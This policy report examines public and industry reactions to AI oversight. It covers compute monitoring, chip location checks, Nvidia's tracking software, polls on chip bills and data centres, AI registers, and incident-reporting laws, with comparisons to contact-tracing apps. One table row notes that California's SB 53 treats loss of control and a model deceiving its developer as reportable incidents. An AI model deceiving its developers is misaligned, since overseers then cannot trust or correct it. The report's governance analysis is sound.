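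Most of the polls also left out the burdens of oversight, such as how much an agency would spend, whether safety testing would delay useful products, and whether cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities. The AI Policy Institute did offer alternatives such as voluntary review, and Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation, but neither specified how much people would have to give up. This omission matters because support can fall when a policy requires something of people, as it did with tracing apps. Far fewer people installed an app than had expressed support in spring 2020, when doing so required nothing of them.

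Researchers could test support better by telling a random half of respondents that a scheme would raise the price of AI services by a certain amount, or delay new models by six months, and comparing the two halves. If support were much lower in the informed half, this would show that the majorities depend on people assuming oversight has no such drawbacks. A small difference would be much stronger evidence of public backing than another poll in which 80 per cent approve of AI safety in general.

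None of these surveys or experiments varied the privacy design or legal safeguards of compute monitoring. Respondents did not compare a regulator that sees only the size of a training run with one that also sees the customer's name, or a scheme that deletes its records after a year with one that keeps them. The results therefore cannot show whether limits on data would change public support much, or whether people would object to police using a list of chip locations.

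## Reactions to compute monitoring and AI data centres

Pollsters have mostly asked about AI oversight in general, but governments have begun to write specific kinds of compute monitoring into law. Chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments have reacted to these measures, while the public has reacted mainly to the data centres that house the chips.

### Four forms of compute monitoring

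| Form | What it reveals | Who learns it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a large training run | The developer and the approximate size of the run | A regulator | In force in the EU; revoked in the United States |
| Identity check on cloud customers | Who owns the customer, and sometimes what it uses the chips for | The data centre and the chip exporter, and the government if they need a licence | In force in the United States for certain foreign customers |
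| Location check on exported chips | Roughly where a chip is | The exporter, and the government if something looks wrong | Before Congress; Nvidia plans its own |
| Verification that hides the workload | Whether one statement about a training run is true | An inspector | Research proposal |

A training-run report tells a regulator who is training a large model and about how much computation that takes. Developers can estimate the amount in advance with a common rule of thumb:

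operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These reports contain no personal data, but they could expose a trade secret, because a rival who knew the number of operations and the amount of text could work out the model's size.

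The United States introduced identity checks on some cloud customers on 19 November 2026, to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

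*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000, so the rule starts at roughly 760 of them, far more than an individual would rent. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online shops. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know who its customer is and what the customer is doing with the chips.

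### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make exporters check that advanced chips have not reached a banned destination. The original Senate bill directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on the chips within 180 days. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee allowed a choice of methods, including inventories at customer sites, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and "pings" that test a chip's location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), kept the choice of methods and extended the deadline to a year.

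Under that version, exporters would have to report only when a check failed to rule out diversion or when they found signs of tampering, so officials would not routinely see where every chip was. This resembles a decentralised tracing app, in which the authority learns nothing about most users. But the bill also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would be closer to a centralised app.

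The House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though it had not by 4 December.

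Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has acted before the law required it to. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking software. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

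The software estimates a chip's location partly from delays in communication, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Suppose a server in a known place sends a message and the chip's reply arrives *t* seconds later. The signal has made the journey twice, so the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre *v* is about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer unless another machine answered in its place.

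Real networks add their own delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell nearby warehouses apart. Nvidia's software covers just over 100,000 chips, probably about 1 per cent or less of the world's AI compute, and the company has not said when the requirement will start.

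### Confirming a fact without seeing the workload

The most private form of monitoring would confirm a single fact, for example that a training run stayed below a threshold, without showing anyone the model or its data. A developer could save a record of the run at regular intervals and give an inspector a hash of each record, made with the same kind of irreversible calculation as in the DP-3T tracing protocol. The inspector would later pick some intervals at random. A sealed computer that both sides trusted would repeat those parts of the run, compare the results with the hashes and output only "yes" or "no".

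If the developer had falsified a share *f* of the intervals, the chance that *k* random checks would catch at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 checks would detect it about 95 per cent of the time. However, checks on a declared run cannot reveal an undeclared one, so an inspector would also need to know where the chips are.

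The Chip Security Act could eventually lead to something like this. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department two years to assess stronger security mechanisms, and then up to two more to require them if it chooses.

### Nvidia's "kill switches" and China's questions

China objected to location checks before any American law required them. In 2025, after the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips had a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* identifies the regulator as the Cyberspace Administration. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the officials were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning", and Nvidia published its response in English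 and Chinese.

In that response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contained any of these features and argued that governments should never require them. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, which Nvidia compared to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company argued that hackers would find and use any kill switch or back door, that each would be a single point of failure, and that their existence would destroy foreign customers' trust in American technology. It did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to.

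Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found flaws in it. It is a good precedent for secret access to data but a weaker one for the Chip Security Act, because an inventory, a certificate or a ping neither reads a customer's data nor turns off a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a more relevant argument, that location verification would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Pings could create that risk, but an auditor counting chips in a building hardly could.

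Critics also disagree about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster had no written record of this. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later made his account more believable, though a feasible check could still be insecure.

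Nvidia's new requirement does not quite contradict its blog post, since the company uses software that customers know about instead of a hidden switch. Customers' consent is less convincing, because a neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse.

### Objections shared with tracing apps

Nvidia's warning about kill switches is largely about function creep. A government that starts by locating chips might later want to disable those it finds in the wrong place, much as Singapore's police turned out to have access to data collected for public health. The company's argument about single points of failure also resembles the DP-3T group's argument against central servers, that a system should stay safe even if someone hostile took control of it.

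Many Singaporeans worried that TraceTogether tracked their location, although it did not. Chinese officials similarly suspected that Nvidia's chips could be used for tracking, which Nvidia denied. In both cases, outsiders had no easy way to check. A public technical description and an independent inspection might reassure them more than a denial from the company or government.

Some objections are purely commercial or diplomatic and have no real counterpart in the tracing apps. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's reaction in July 2026 to the plan to put three chip bills in the defence bill. Nvidia also has money at stake. Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion in one quarter selling less advanced chips in China, and buyers there have reason to avoid chips that might send information to Washington.

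Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fought the Clipper Chip in the 1990s because it would have let the government listen to private conversations. Such groups have much less reason to object to a record of where a company keeps its chips. Identity checks on cloud customers are more objectionable to them than location records, particularly if a government lowered the threshold for checks far enough to include individuals.

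Cloud companies seem more likely to argue about cost and scope than about principle. They can comment on the American rule until 19 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says key points to raise are the threshold and how the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese companies from the rest, which would reduce how much of their business the rule covers while keeping them compliant.

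Governments can also offer the companies something in return. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, supporters argue that location checks would allow the United States to relax its export controls and approve larger shipments to trusted partners, and the bill mentions this benefit. For a foreign cloud company, easier access to chips could outweigh the burden of the checks. Singapore made a similar offer when it promised to relax social restrictions as more people joined TraceTogether.

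### A poll on three chip-security bills

*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,023 likely American voters in June 2026 about the three bills, which Congress later considered including in the defence bill.

| Bill and what it would do | Support | Oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats in support | Independents in support |
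|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act: more congressional oversight of chip exports | 66% | 13% | 72% | 63% | 61% |
| MATCH Act: allies must match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 77% | 59% | 50% |
| Chip Security Act: exporters must add security checks and report signs of diversion | 60% | 15% | 68% | 57% | 54% |

This is the most direct evidence of public support for compute monitoring, but the institute described the Chip Security Act very favourably, as requiring "security checks" and reports of chips going to banned countries or users. Someone could support the Act without knowing that it might involve tracking chips' locations, or that Nvidia thought built-in controls would help hackers. A quarter of respondents were neither for nor against the Act.

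That month, the same institute also found 59 to 78 per cent support for federal oversight of AI, depending on the question, so the 60 per cent is near the bottom of that range. There is no sign that people like chip monitoring more than AI regulation in general. Respondents may have found the bill harder to understand, or been less interested in chips than in the models people use.

The poll framed the bills as a national security matter, as politicians do. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Chip Security Act was about "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department gave a similar reason for its identity checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Two-thirds of the institute's respondents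 thought keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries should come before faster innovation, while 21 per cent put innovation first. Asked to choose between restricting chip sales for security reasons and maximising exports, 64 per cent chose restriction and 25 per cent exports.

The security framing may have changed who supported monitoring. Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support the Chip Security Act, but in another poll that month, Democrats were five points more likely than Republicans to prefer mandatory AI safety standards. The difference could also be because the Act and safety standards differ in substance, or because a Republican government was in office. A researcher could separate these explanations by describing the same location check to one random group as a defence against China and to another as a way to prevent AI accidents.

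American voters were also judging a scheme that would mostly monitor people abroad. In the privacy calculus, the cost *c* falls on foreign companies and their customers, while voters get whatever security the scheme provides. The poll therefore cannot predict how Malaysians or Brazilians would react to American monitoring of data centres in their countries, or how Americans would react to similar checks at home.

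### Opposition to local data centres

Most people never see a chip or a compliance report, so data centres are where most of the public comes into contact with AI infrastructure. Resistance from neighbours can be strong and grow quickly, although objecting to a data centre's construction is different from objecting to monitoring it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of American adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 per cent in February and March 2026 to 61 per cent in June and July. Support fell from 21 to 14 per cent, so the rise came from both former supporters and people who had been neutral. Over the same months, the share who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent, and expectations of AI's effect on the country barely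 changed.

So the new opposition did not come from a general turn against AI. The survey's comparison of users and non-users supports this. Of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29 per cent expected it to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of those who had not used it. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60 per cent of frequent users and 64 per cent of non-users.

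The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, instead concludes that people judge data centres by their opinion of the AI industry. It bases this on a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills, which it concludes people judged on their own pros and cons. The two findings are compatible if people distinguish the technology from the companies. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still resent the company that wants to build a data centre next door, and most Americans in a later poll did not trust big technology companies at all over data centres.

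Practical worries also matter. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) surveyed 2,187 people in March 2026 for *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*. More than 45 per cent named electricity use as their biggest environmental concern about data centres, while 27 per cent named water use, 12 per cent groundwater contamination and 5 per cent noise. The question covered only environmental concerns, so the results don't show how many people were more worried about AI itself.

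In the same survey, 52 per cent supported a national, state or county ban, but, as in the tracing-app surveys, each further question could only raise the total. Clark and colleagues asked everyone about a national ban, which 35 per cent supported. They then asked only those who had not said yes about a state ban, and only those who had still not said yes about a county ban. About 10 per cent of respondents supported both a ban and a data centre in their own county, so some answers were confused or lightly held.

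Opposition looks much lower in other polls. Axios reports one by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which 38 per cent of respondents would support a data centre near their home and 34 per cent would oppose it. Yet nearly half wanted a temporary ban on construction, and only 16 per cent opposed one. The Annenberg figures are better evidence of a change in opposition than of its precise level, since the same organisation asked about local data centres both times.

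Opposition to data centres has had practical effects. Clark and colleagues counted more than 50 counties with bans, most of them temporary, and at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. But opinion alone does not determine where resistance succeeds. Texans and Michiganders supported a state ban at similar rates, yet 12 counties in Michigan had banned data centres, compared with only one in Texas. A national survey of support for compute monitoring could likewise miss determined resistance in the few places where inspectors would need to go.

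### How AI rules changed a poll on local bans

A June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters suggests that rules for AI can make people more willing to accept a data centre in their community. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports the answers to two questions about such a data centre.

| Data centre on offer | Keep it out | Allow it | Neither answer |
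|---|---|---|---|
| With no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| With AI safety rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The institute describes this as a 19-point fall in opposition, but the alternative to a ban differed between the two questions, so the fall does not show that 19 per cent of voters changed their minds about data centres. Someone who prefers a regulated data centre to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated data centre, would choose the ban in the first row and the regulated centre in the second without changing their preferences. Those who chose the ban in the first question therefore included both people who wanted no data centre at all and people for whom a ban was the only way to reject unregulated AI.

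The regulated data centre still did not win a majority, although the institute's announcement refers to "majority support". It led the ban by nine points, with a margin of error of about eight points after accounting for the sample's weighting, so the true lead could be very small.

The institute also reports that 72 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans would accept a data centre with AI rules. These figures almost certainly come from a separate question that asked respondents to choose between a regulated centre and an unregulated one. Overall, 74 per cent chose the regulated centre and 6 per cent chose the unregulated one. Neither option let respondents say they wanted no data centre, so those who chose the regulated one did not necessarily support building it.

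Even so, the rules made some difference, although safety rules for AI would not reduce a neighbour's electricity bill or the noise of cooling fans. If people cared only about such local effects, they should have answered both questions the same way. The result fits the Virginia researchers' view that opposition to data centres is partly a judgement on the AI industry, though the phrase "safety guardrails" may simply have sounded reassuring.

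### Applying the predictors to a monitoring scheme

If a government wants cloud companies to report every customer that uses more than a certain amount of computing power in a month, trust matters mainly in deciding who should receive the reports. In the United States, an independent body of technical experts would probably be more popular than a new federal agency, based on Navigator Research's poll. The evidence for choosing the expert body is moderate, but there is only weak evidence that this choice would increase support for the scheme itself.

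The reports should contain the customer's identity and total usage, but nothing about the customer's data or code. This would answer the most reasonable objections of cloud customers and foreign buyers, but there is little evidence that it would increase public support.

The evidence is stronger for limits on use. The law could forbid police and other agencies from using the reports for unrelated purposes, and require new legislation before anyone could add remote disabling to a location check. The tracing-app experiments on police access are fairly good evidence for such limits when the reports identify individuals, but nobody seems to have tested their effect for records about companies. A deletion date is worth including to limit the damage from a leak, but would probably add little public support. Before promising any of these limits, officials should check which existing laws could override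 them, which Singapore's government failed to do. This advice rests mainly on that one case, but following it takes very little effort.

How a government presents compute monitoring will probably affect who supports it. A national-security argument appears to appeal to Republicans in the United States, but Chinese officials and foreign customers will hear it too, and may conclude that the monitoring is for espionage. If the scheme needs international cooperation, describing it as accident prevention may be safer. The evidence for either choice is weak, because no experiment has compared different ways of presenting compute monitoring.

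Showing that the scheme works is likely to matter more. The overseer could publish how many diverted chips it found, how often its location checks were wrong and what happened after each alarm. This advice has the broadest evidence, from both tracing apps and climate policy, although most of that evidence is correlational and comes from outside AI.

The government could make planning permission for a data centre depend on the operator joining the scheme. The AI Policy Institute's poll supports this only weakly, because it covered one country and did not specify the rules. It also found that 38 per cent of respondents would keep a data centre out of their area even if it were regulated, and some of them may care more about who pays for the electricity than about regulation.

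## Registers of AI models and systems

Governments usually publish at least part of an AI register, whereas most people will never see the information that compute monitoring gives officials. Most existing registers list particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or checking parking for a city. Few cover the powerful models that most concern safety researchers. There is little evidence on what the public thinks of either kind of register.

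### What existing registers record

| Register | Who files | What an entry contains | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database for high-risk AI systems | Companies that supply the systems, and public bodies that use them | Purpose, data, operating logic and status; public bodies add summaries of impact assessments | Most entries, but not those for policing, migration and border control |
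| China's filings for algorithms and generative AI | Companies whose services could influence public opinion | Purpose, type of algorithm and a self-assessment; generative AI services also need a safety assessment | The service, the company and a filing number, with a short description of algorithms |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central government departments and some agencies | Purpose, data, human oversight and risks | The record, without sensitive details |
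| Amsterdam and Dutch national registers | Public bodies, voluntarily at first | Purpose, data, human oversight and risks | Whatever the body publishes |

The EU database will cover areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, including schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each entry must contain. A supplier gives its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, and a declaration that the system complies with the law. A public body that uses the system files a separate entry summarising its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

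Private companies that only use a system do not have to file anything, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a prototype of the database. A job applicant could therefore learn that a screening tool exists, but not which employers use it. Systems that help control water, electricity or road traffic go into national registers instead. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public entries to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, but keeps records of real-world trials confidential unless the company agrees to publish them.

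It is unclear when companies must start registering. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had just postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, without changing the date for the article on registration. Henning's *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027. The postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, and a supplier can hardly declare compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. December 2027 is therefore the most realistic start date.

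Even then, the database will be incomplete because the Act will not apply to most systems already on the market unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warn that this exemption encourages companies to launch risky systems before the deadline.

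### Registers of powerful models

A register of public-sector uses can help someone find out what influenced a decision about their benefits. A register of powerful models would mainly help a government know which models could cause widespread harm and who is responsible for them. A model may have thousands of uses, so neither register can replace the other.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include models above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The list must protect trade secrets, and developers send their technical documentation to the authorities, not the public. The proposal in *AI Model Registries* would go further by requiring developers to file safety information before releasing a model.

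China's filing system for generative AI covers services of any size that are open to the Chinese public and could influence opinion. It therefore includes many weak models but could miss a very powerful one that a company uses only internally. It focuses mainly on the content AI produces for the public, so it is a poor substitute for a register of dangerous capabilities.

### How many organisations file

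In China, companies must complete the process before they can legally offer a generative AI service of this kind to the public. The country's internet regulator had listed 302 such services by the end of 2024. Because the process is compulsory, as with Qatar's app, this number is not evidence of support.

Compliance has been much weaker where governments had to report on themselves. Britain made its transparency records compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. There is no complete list of the tools departments use, so it is hard to say what share was missing. In the Netherlands, the national audit office found 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, including experiments. It reported that only 5 per cent were in the national register, though registration was still voluntary for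 most of them.

These figures are nearly two years old, and both governments may have improved since. But they suggest that a citizen who searches a register and finds nothing cannot tell whether the government has no such system or failed to list it. Tracing apps did not have this problem, because people who never installed one knew they were not using it.

### Public awareness in Amsterdam

Amsterdam opened its algorithm register in September 2020. Nearly three years later, the city's research department invited 200 randomly chosen members of its survey panel to answer questions about algorithms, and 99 did so. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports the results:

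| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Knew that the city used algorithms | 52% |
| Cared whether the city used one to make a decision | 57% |
| Had never heard of the register | 94% |
| Would use the register | 39% |
| Were not sure whether they would use it | 45% |
| Wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm | 90% |

At most 6 per cent of respondents could have knowingly consulted the register. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about ten points on the 39 per cent who said they would use the register. But three-quarters of respondents said they were interested in the subject, so awareness among Amsterdammers overall was probably no higher.

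Respondents' comments help explain why so many were unsure about using the register. One person said it would be useful only if they already knew that an algorithm had been involved in a decision. Others did not understand what it contained, even after reading a short explanation. People may want the information when a decision affects them and have little reason to browse the register before then.

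Many people also don't know what they could do with the information. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* describes an April 2025 survey sent to 10,000 members of a Dutch citizens' panel. Nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes an important decision about them. Decision letters could mention this right and link to the register entry, which would inform people who would never look for either.

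### Whether disclosure raises trust

The best experiments on disclosure concern individual decisions, not registers. *Explaining why the computer says no* (2023) compares two kinds of transparency, accessibility (whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm) and explainability (whether people received reasons for the decision). It uses hypothetical cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanations had the larger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the human official. But the effects differed between the two cases, and the study concludes that making an algorithm accessible is not enough to win citizens' trust.

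A typical register entry is closer to accessibility than to explanation, because it describes a system in general terms but does not give a visa applicant the reason the system recommended refusing them.

*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021) reports two experiments on a police system that also support giving explanations. Participants all saw the same recommendation from an algorithm, with a randomly assigned explanation, and then decided whether to report an online fraud. In the first experiment, with 717 people, trust increased greatly, and by similar amounts, whether the explanation covered the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added advice on what else participants could do.

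*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) concludes that explanations of any form increased trust and affected people's behavior. The researchers suggest that people may just appreciate the government's effort to explain. If so, a government could also gain trust with an explanation that contains very little information, and higher trust would not show that the system deserved it.

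These experiments showed the explanation to every participant, as the app experiments did with descriptions of privacy design. In practice, only people who choose to read a register would see its entries. If an entry raised trust by ten points among its readers, but only 6 per cent of the population read it, average trust would rise by 0.6 points.

### Lessons from published source code

For contact-tracing apps, the nearest equivalents to a register were published source code and impact assessments. The developers of Germany's app released its code, but the government had also changed the app's design, so it is unclear how much publishing the code helped win over campaigners. Few ordinary users probably read the code. If its publication reassured them, that was probably because experts examined the code and journalists reported their findings.

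AI registers could work in the same way. A lawyer might use an entry to challenge a decision, or a journalist might notice that a city has bought a system that another city abandoned. A register used like this would be more valuable than its visitor numbers suggest. A register could also reduce support for a system by revealing its faults, even if people approve of the register itself.

Perceived usefulness was among the best predictors of tracing-app acceptance, which is a problem for a register hardly anyone has heard of. People may support it in principle, as most Americans support publishing safety tests, but are unlikely to defend it if a government wants to cut its budget or shorten its entries. Officials could make the benefits more visible by publicising cases where an entry led to a correction or a successful appeal. It is reasonable to infer from the app surveys that this would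 increase support, but nobody appears to have tested it on a register.

### Disputes over secrecy

Police forces and border agencies argue that public entries could help people evade their systems. The EU's compromise, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 49*, puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the register that the public cannot see. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the information about these systems that does not have to be registered at all, including a description of how the system works and, for public bodies, the summaries of impact assessments.

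The objection to this secrecy is that these systems can have especially serious consequences for individuals. Police access also put Germans and Americans off tracing apps. The case for secrecy is much stronger for details that would help someone evade a system than for the whole entry, so an agency could withhold those details and still disclose that the system exists, what its general purpose is and who checks it.

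Companies also worry about trade secrets. The public EU entry requires only a basic description of a system's data and logic, so it should reveal little that a competitor could copy. Regulators can demand more in private, but under the July 2026 law, the EU's AI Office may use information from its investigations only to enforce the Act, which is a form of purpose limitation. These protections mean that outsiders often cannot check whether an entry is accurate.

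Some suppliers claim that their system falls in a high-risk area but is not itself high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. The Commission proposed exempting them from registration. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil-society groups feared that companies would use it to escape enforcement. The final law kept the registration requirement but shortened the form, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*.

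Such a supplier must still name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. The summary is the greater loss because it would have helped outsiders spot a dubious claim. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public has to trust them to do so.

### Small developers and open-source models

Filling in a form takes little work, but producing the documents behind it can be expensive. A start-up that supplies a high-risk system must assess and document it before filing the declaration of compliance. The July 2026 law therefore lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality-management system, which saves them more money than deleting two lines from a form. Previously, only the very smallest companies could use it.

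Open-source developers often don't know who uses their models or for what. The EU database largely avoids this problem by requiring registration from whoever supplies a system for a high-risk purpose. For example, someone who turns a general-purpose model into a tool for grading exams has to register, but someone who only publishes the model does not.

A register of powerful models could exempt most small developers by using a compute threshold. Suppose an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would then take

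10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

and cost about $14 million. A developer who can afford that can also afford to file an entry. However, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls as chips improve, and developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computation. A government would have to revise the threshold from time to time, and a lower one would bring in smaller developers.

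### When registration becomes licensing

Some developers fear that a government will first require them to register a model and later require its approval to release one. China's system shows that this fear is reasonable. Officials there call the process a filing, but they review a generative AI service's safety assessment before listing it, so in practice a company needs their approval.

A register does not have to work like a licence. American medical-device makers must register with the Food and Drug Administration, under whose rules registration does not mean approval. The agency requires separate approval for riskier devices, under a different legal test. In the EU, most suppliers of high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance and enter the information in the register themselves. Some biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition, may first need a certificate from an independent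 assessor, which is much closer to a licence.

The important legal question is whether an official can refuse a complete filing. A law meant to create only a register could require the authority to accept every complete filing, and require new legislation before a model's release could depend on approval. This would guard against function creep, but a later parliament could still introduce licences, and the register would make that easier by identifying the developers. People who favour licensing would see this as an advantage, so a government that wants support from both sides should say at the outset whether it is proposing a register or a licensing scheme.

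## Reporting of AI incidents

An authority can use a register to see which AI systems exist, but it needs incident reports to learn how they fail. Most reports have to come from the companies whose systems went wrong, so the companies' willingness to report matters as much as public support for the scheme.

### From event to published lesson

Incident reporting begins when someone notices that an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. That person has to tell whoever in the company decides what to report, and the company has to file a report. The authority then deals with anything urgent, investigates the causes and publishes what other developers can learn. If noticing, passing on, filing, investigating and publishing each independently succeeded 80 per cent of the time, about 33 per cent of incidents (0.8⁵) would lead to a published lesson.

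The main laws in Europe and the United States deal mostly with filing.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of the systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
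| EU AI Act and code of practice, powerful models | Developers of models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
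| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Close to California's list | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it only details a reporting duty that the AI Act already places on companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code and that the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company can therefore meet every deadline and still report late if its engineers notice a problem and nobody tells the people who file reports.

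None of these laws makes the reports themselves public. California exempts them from public-records requests, but its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The office must also accept reports from members of the public.

### How many app users reported a positive test

The closest equivalent to reporting an AI incident in contact tracing was telling the app about one's own positive test. Doing so mainly helped other people, and it could cause trouble for the user's friends and family, who might have to stay home without pay.

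In Singapore, 70 to 80 per cent of infected users agreed to upload their data, according to Masel and colleagues. Half of those who agreed did so within 30 minutes of the text message giving their result. In a controlled trial on the Spanish island of La Gomera, 64 per cent of participants who received a code entered it in the app. The trial used simulated infections, so reporting burdened participants less than it would have in reality.

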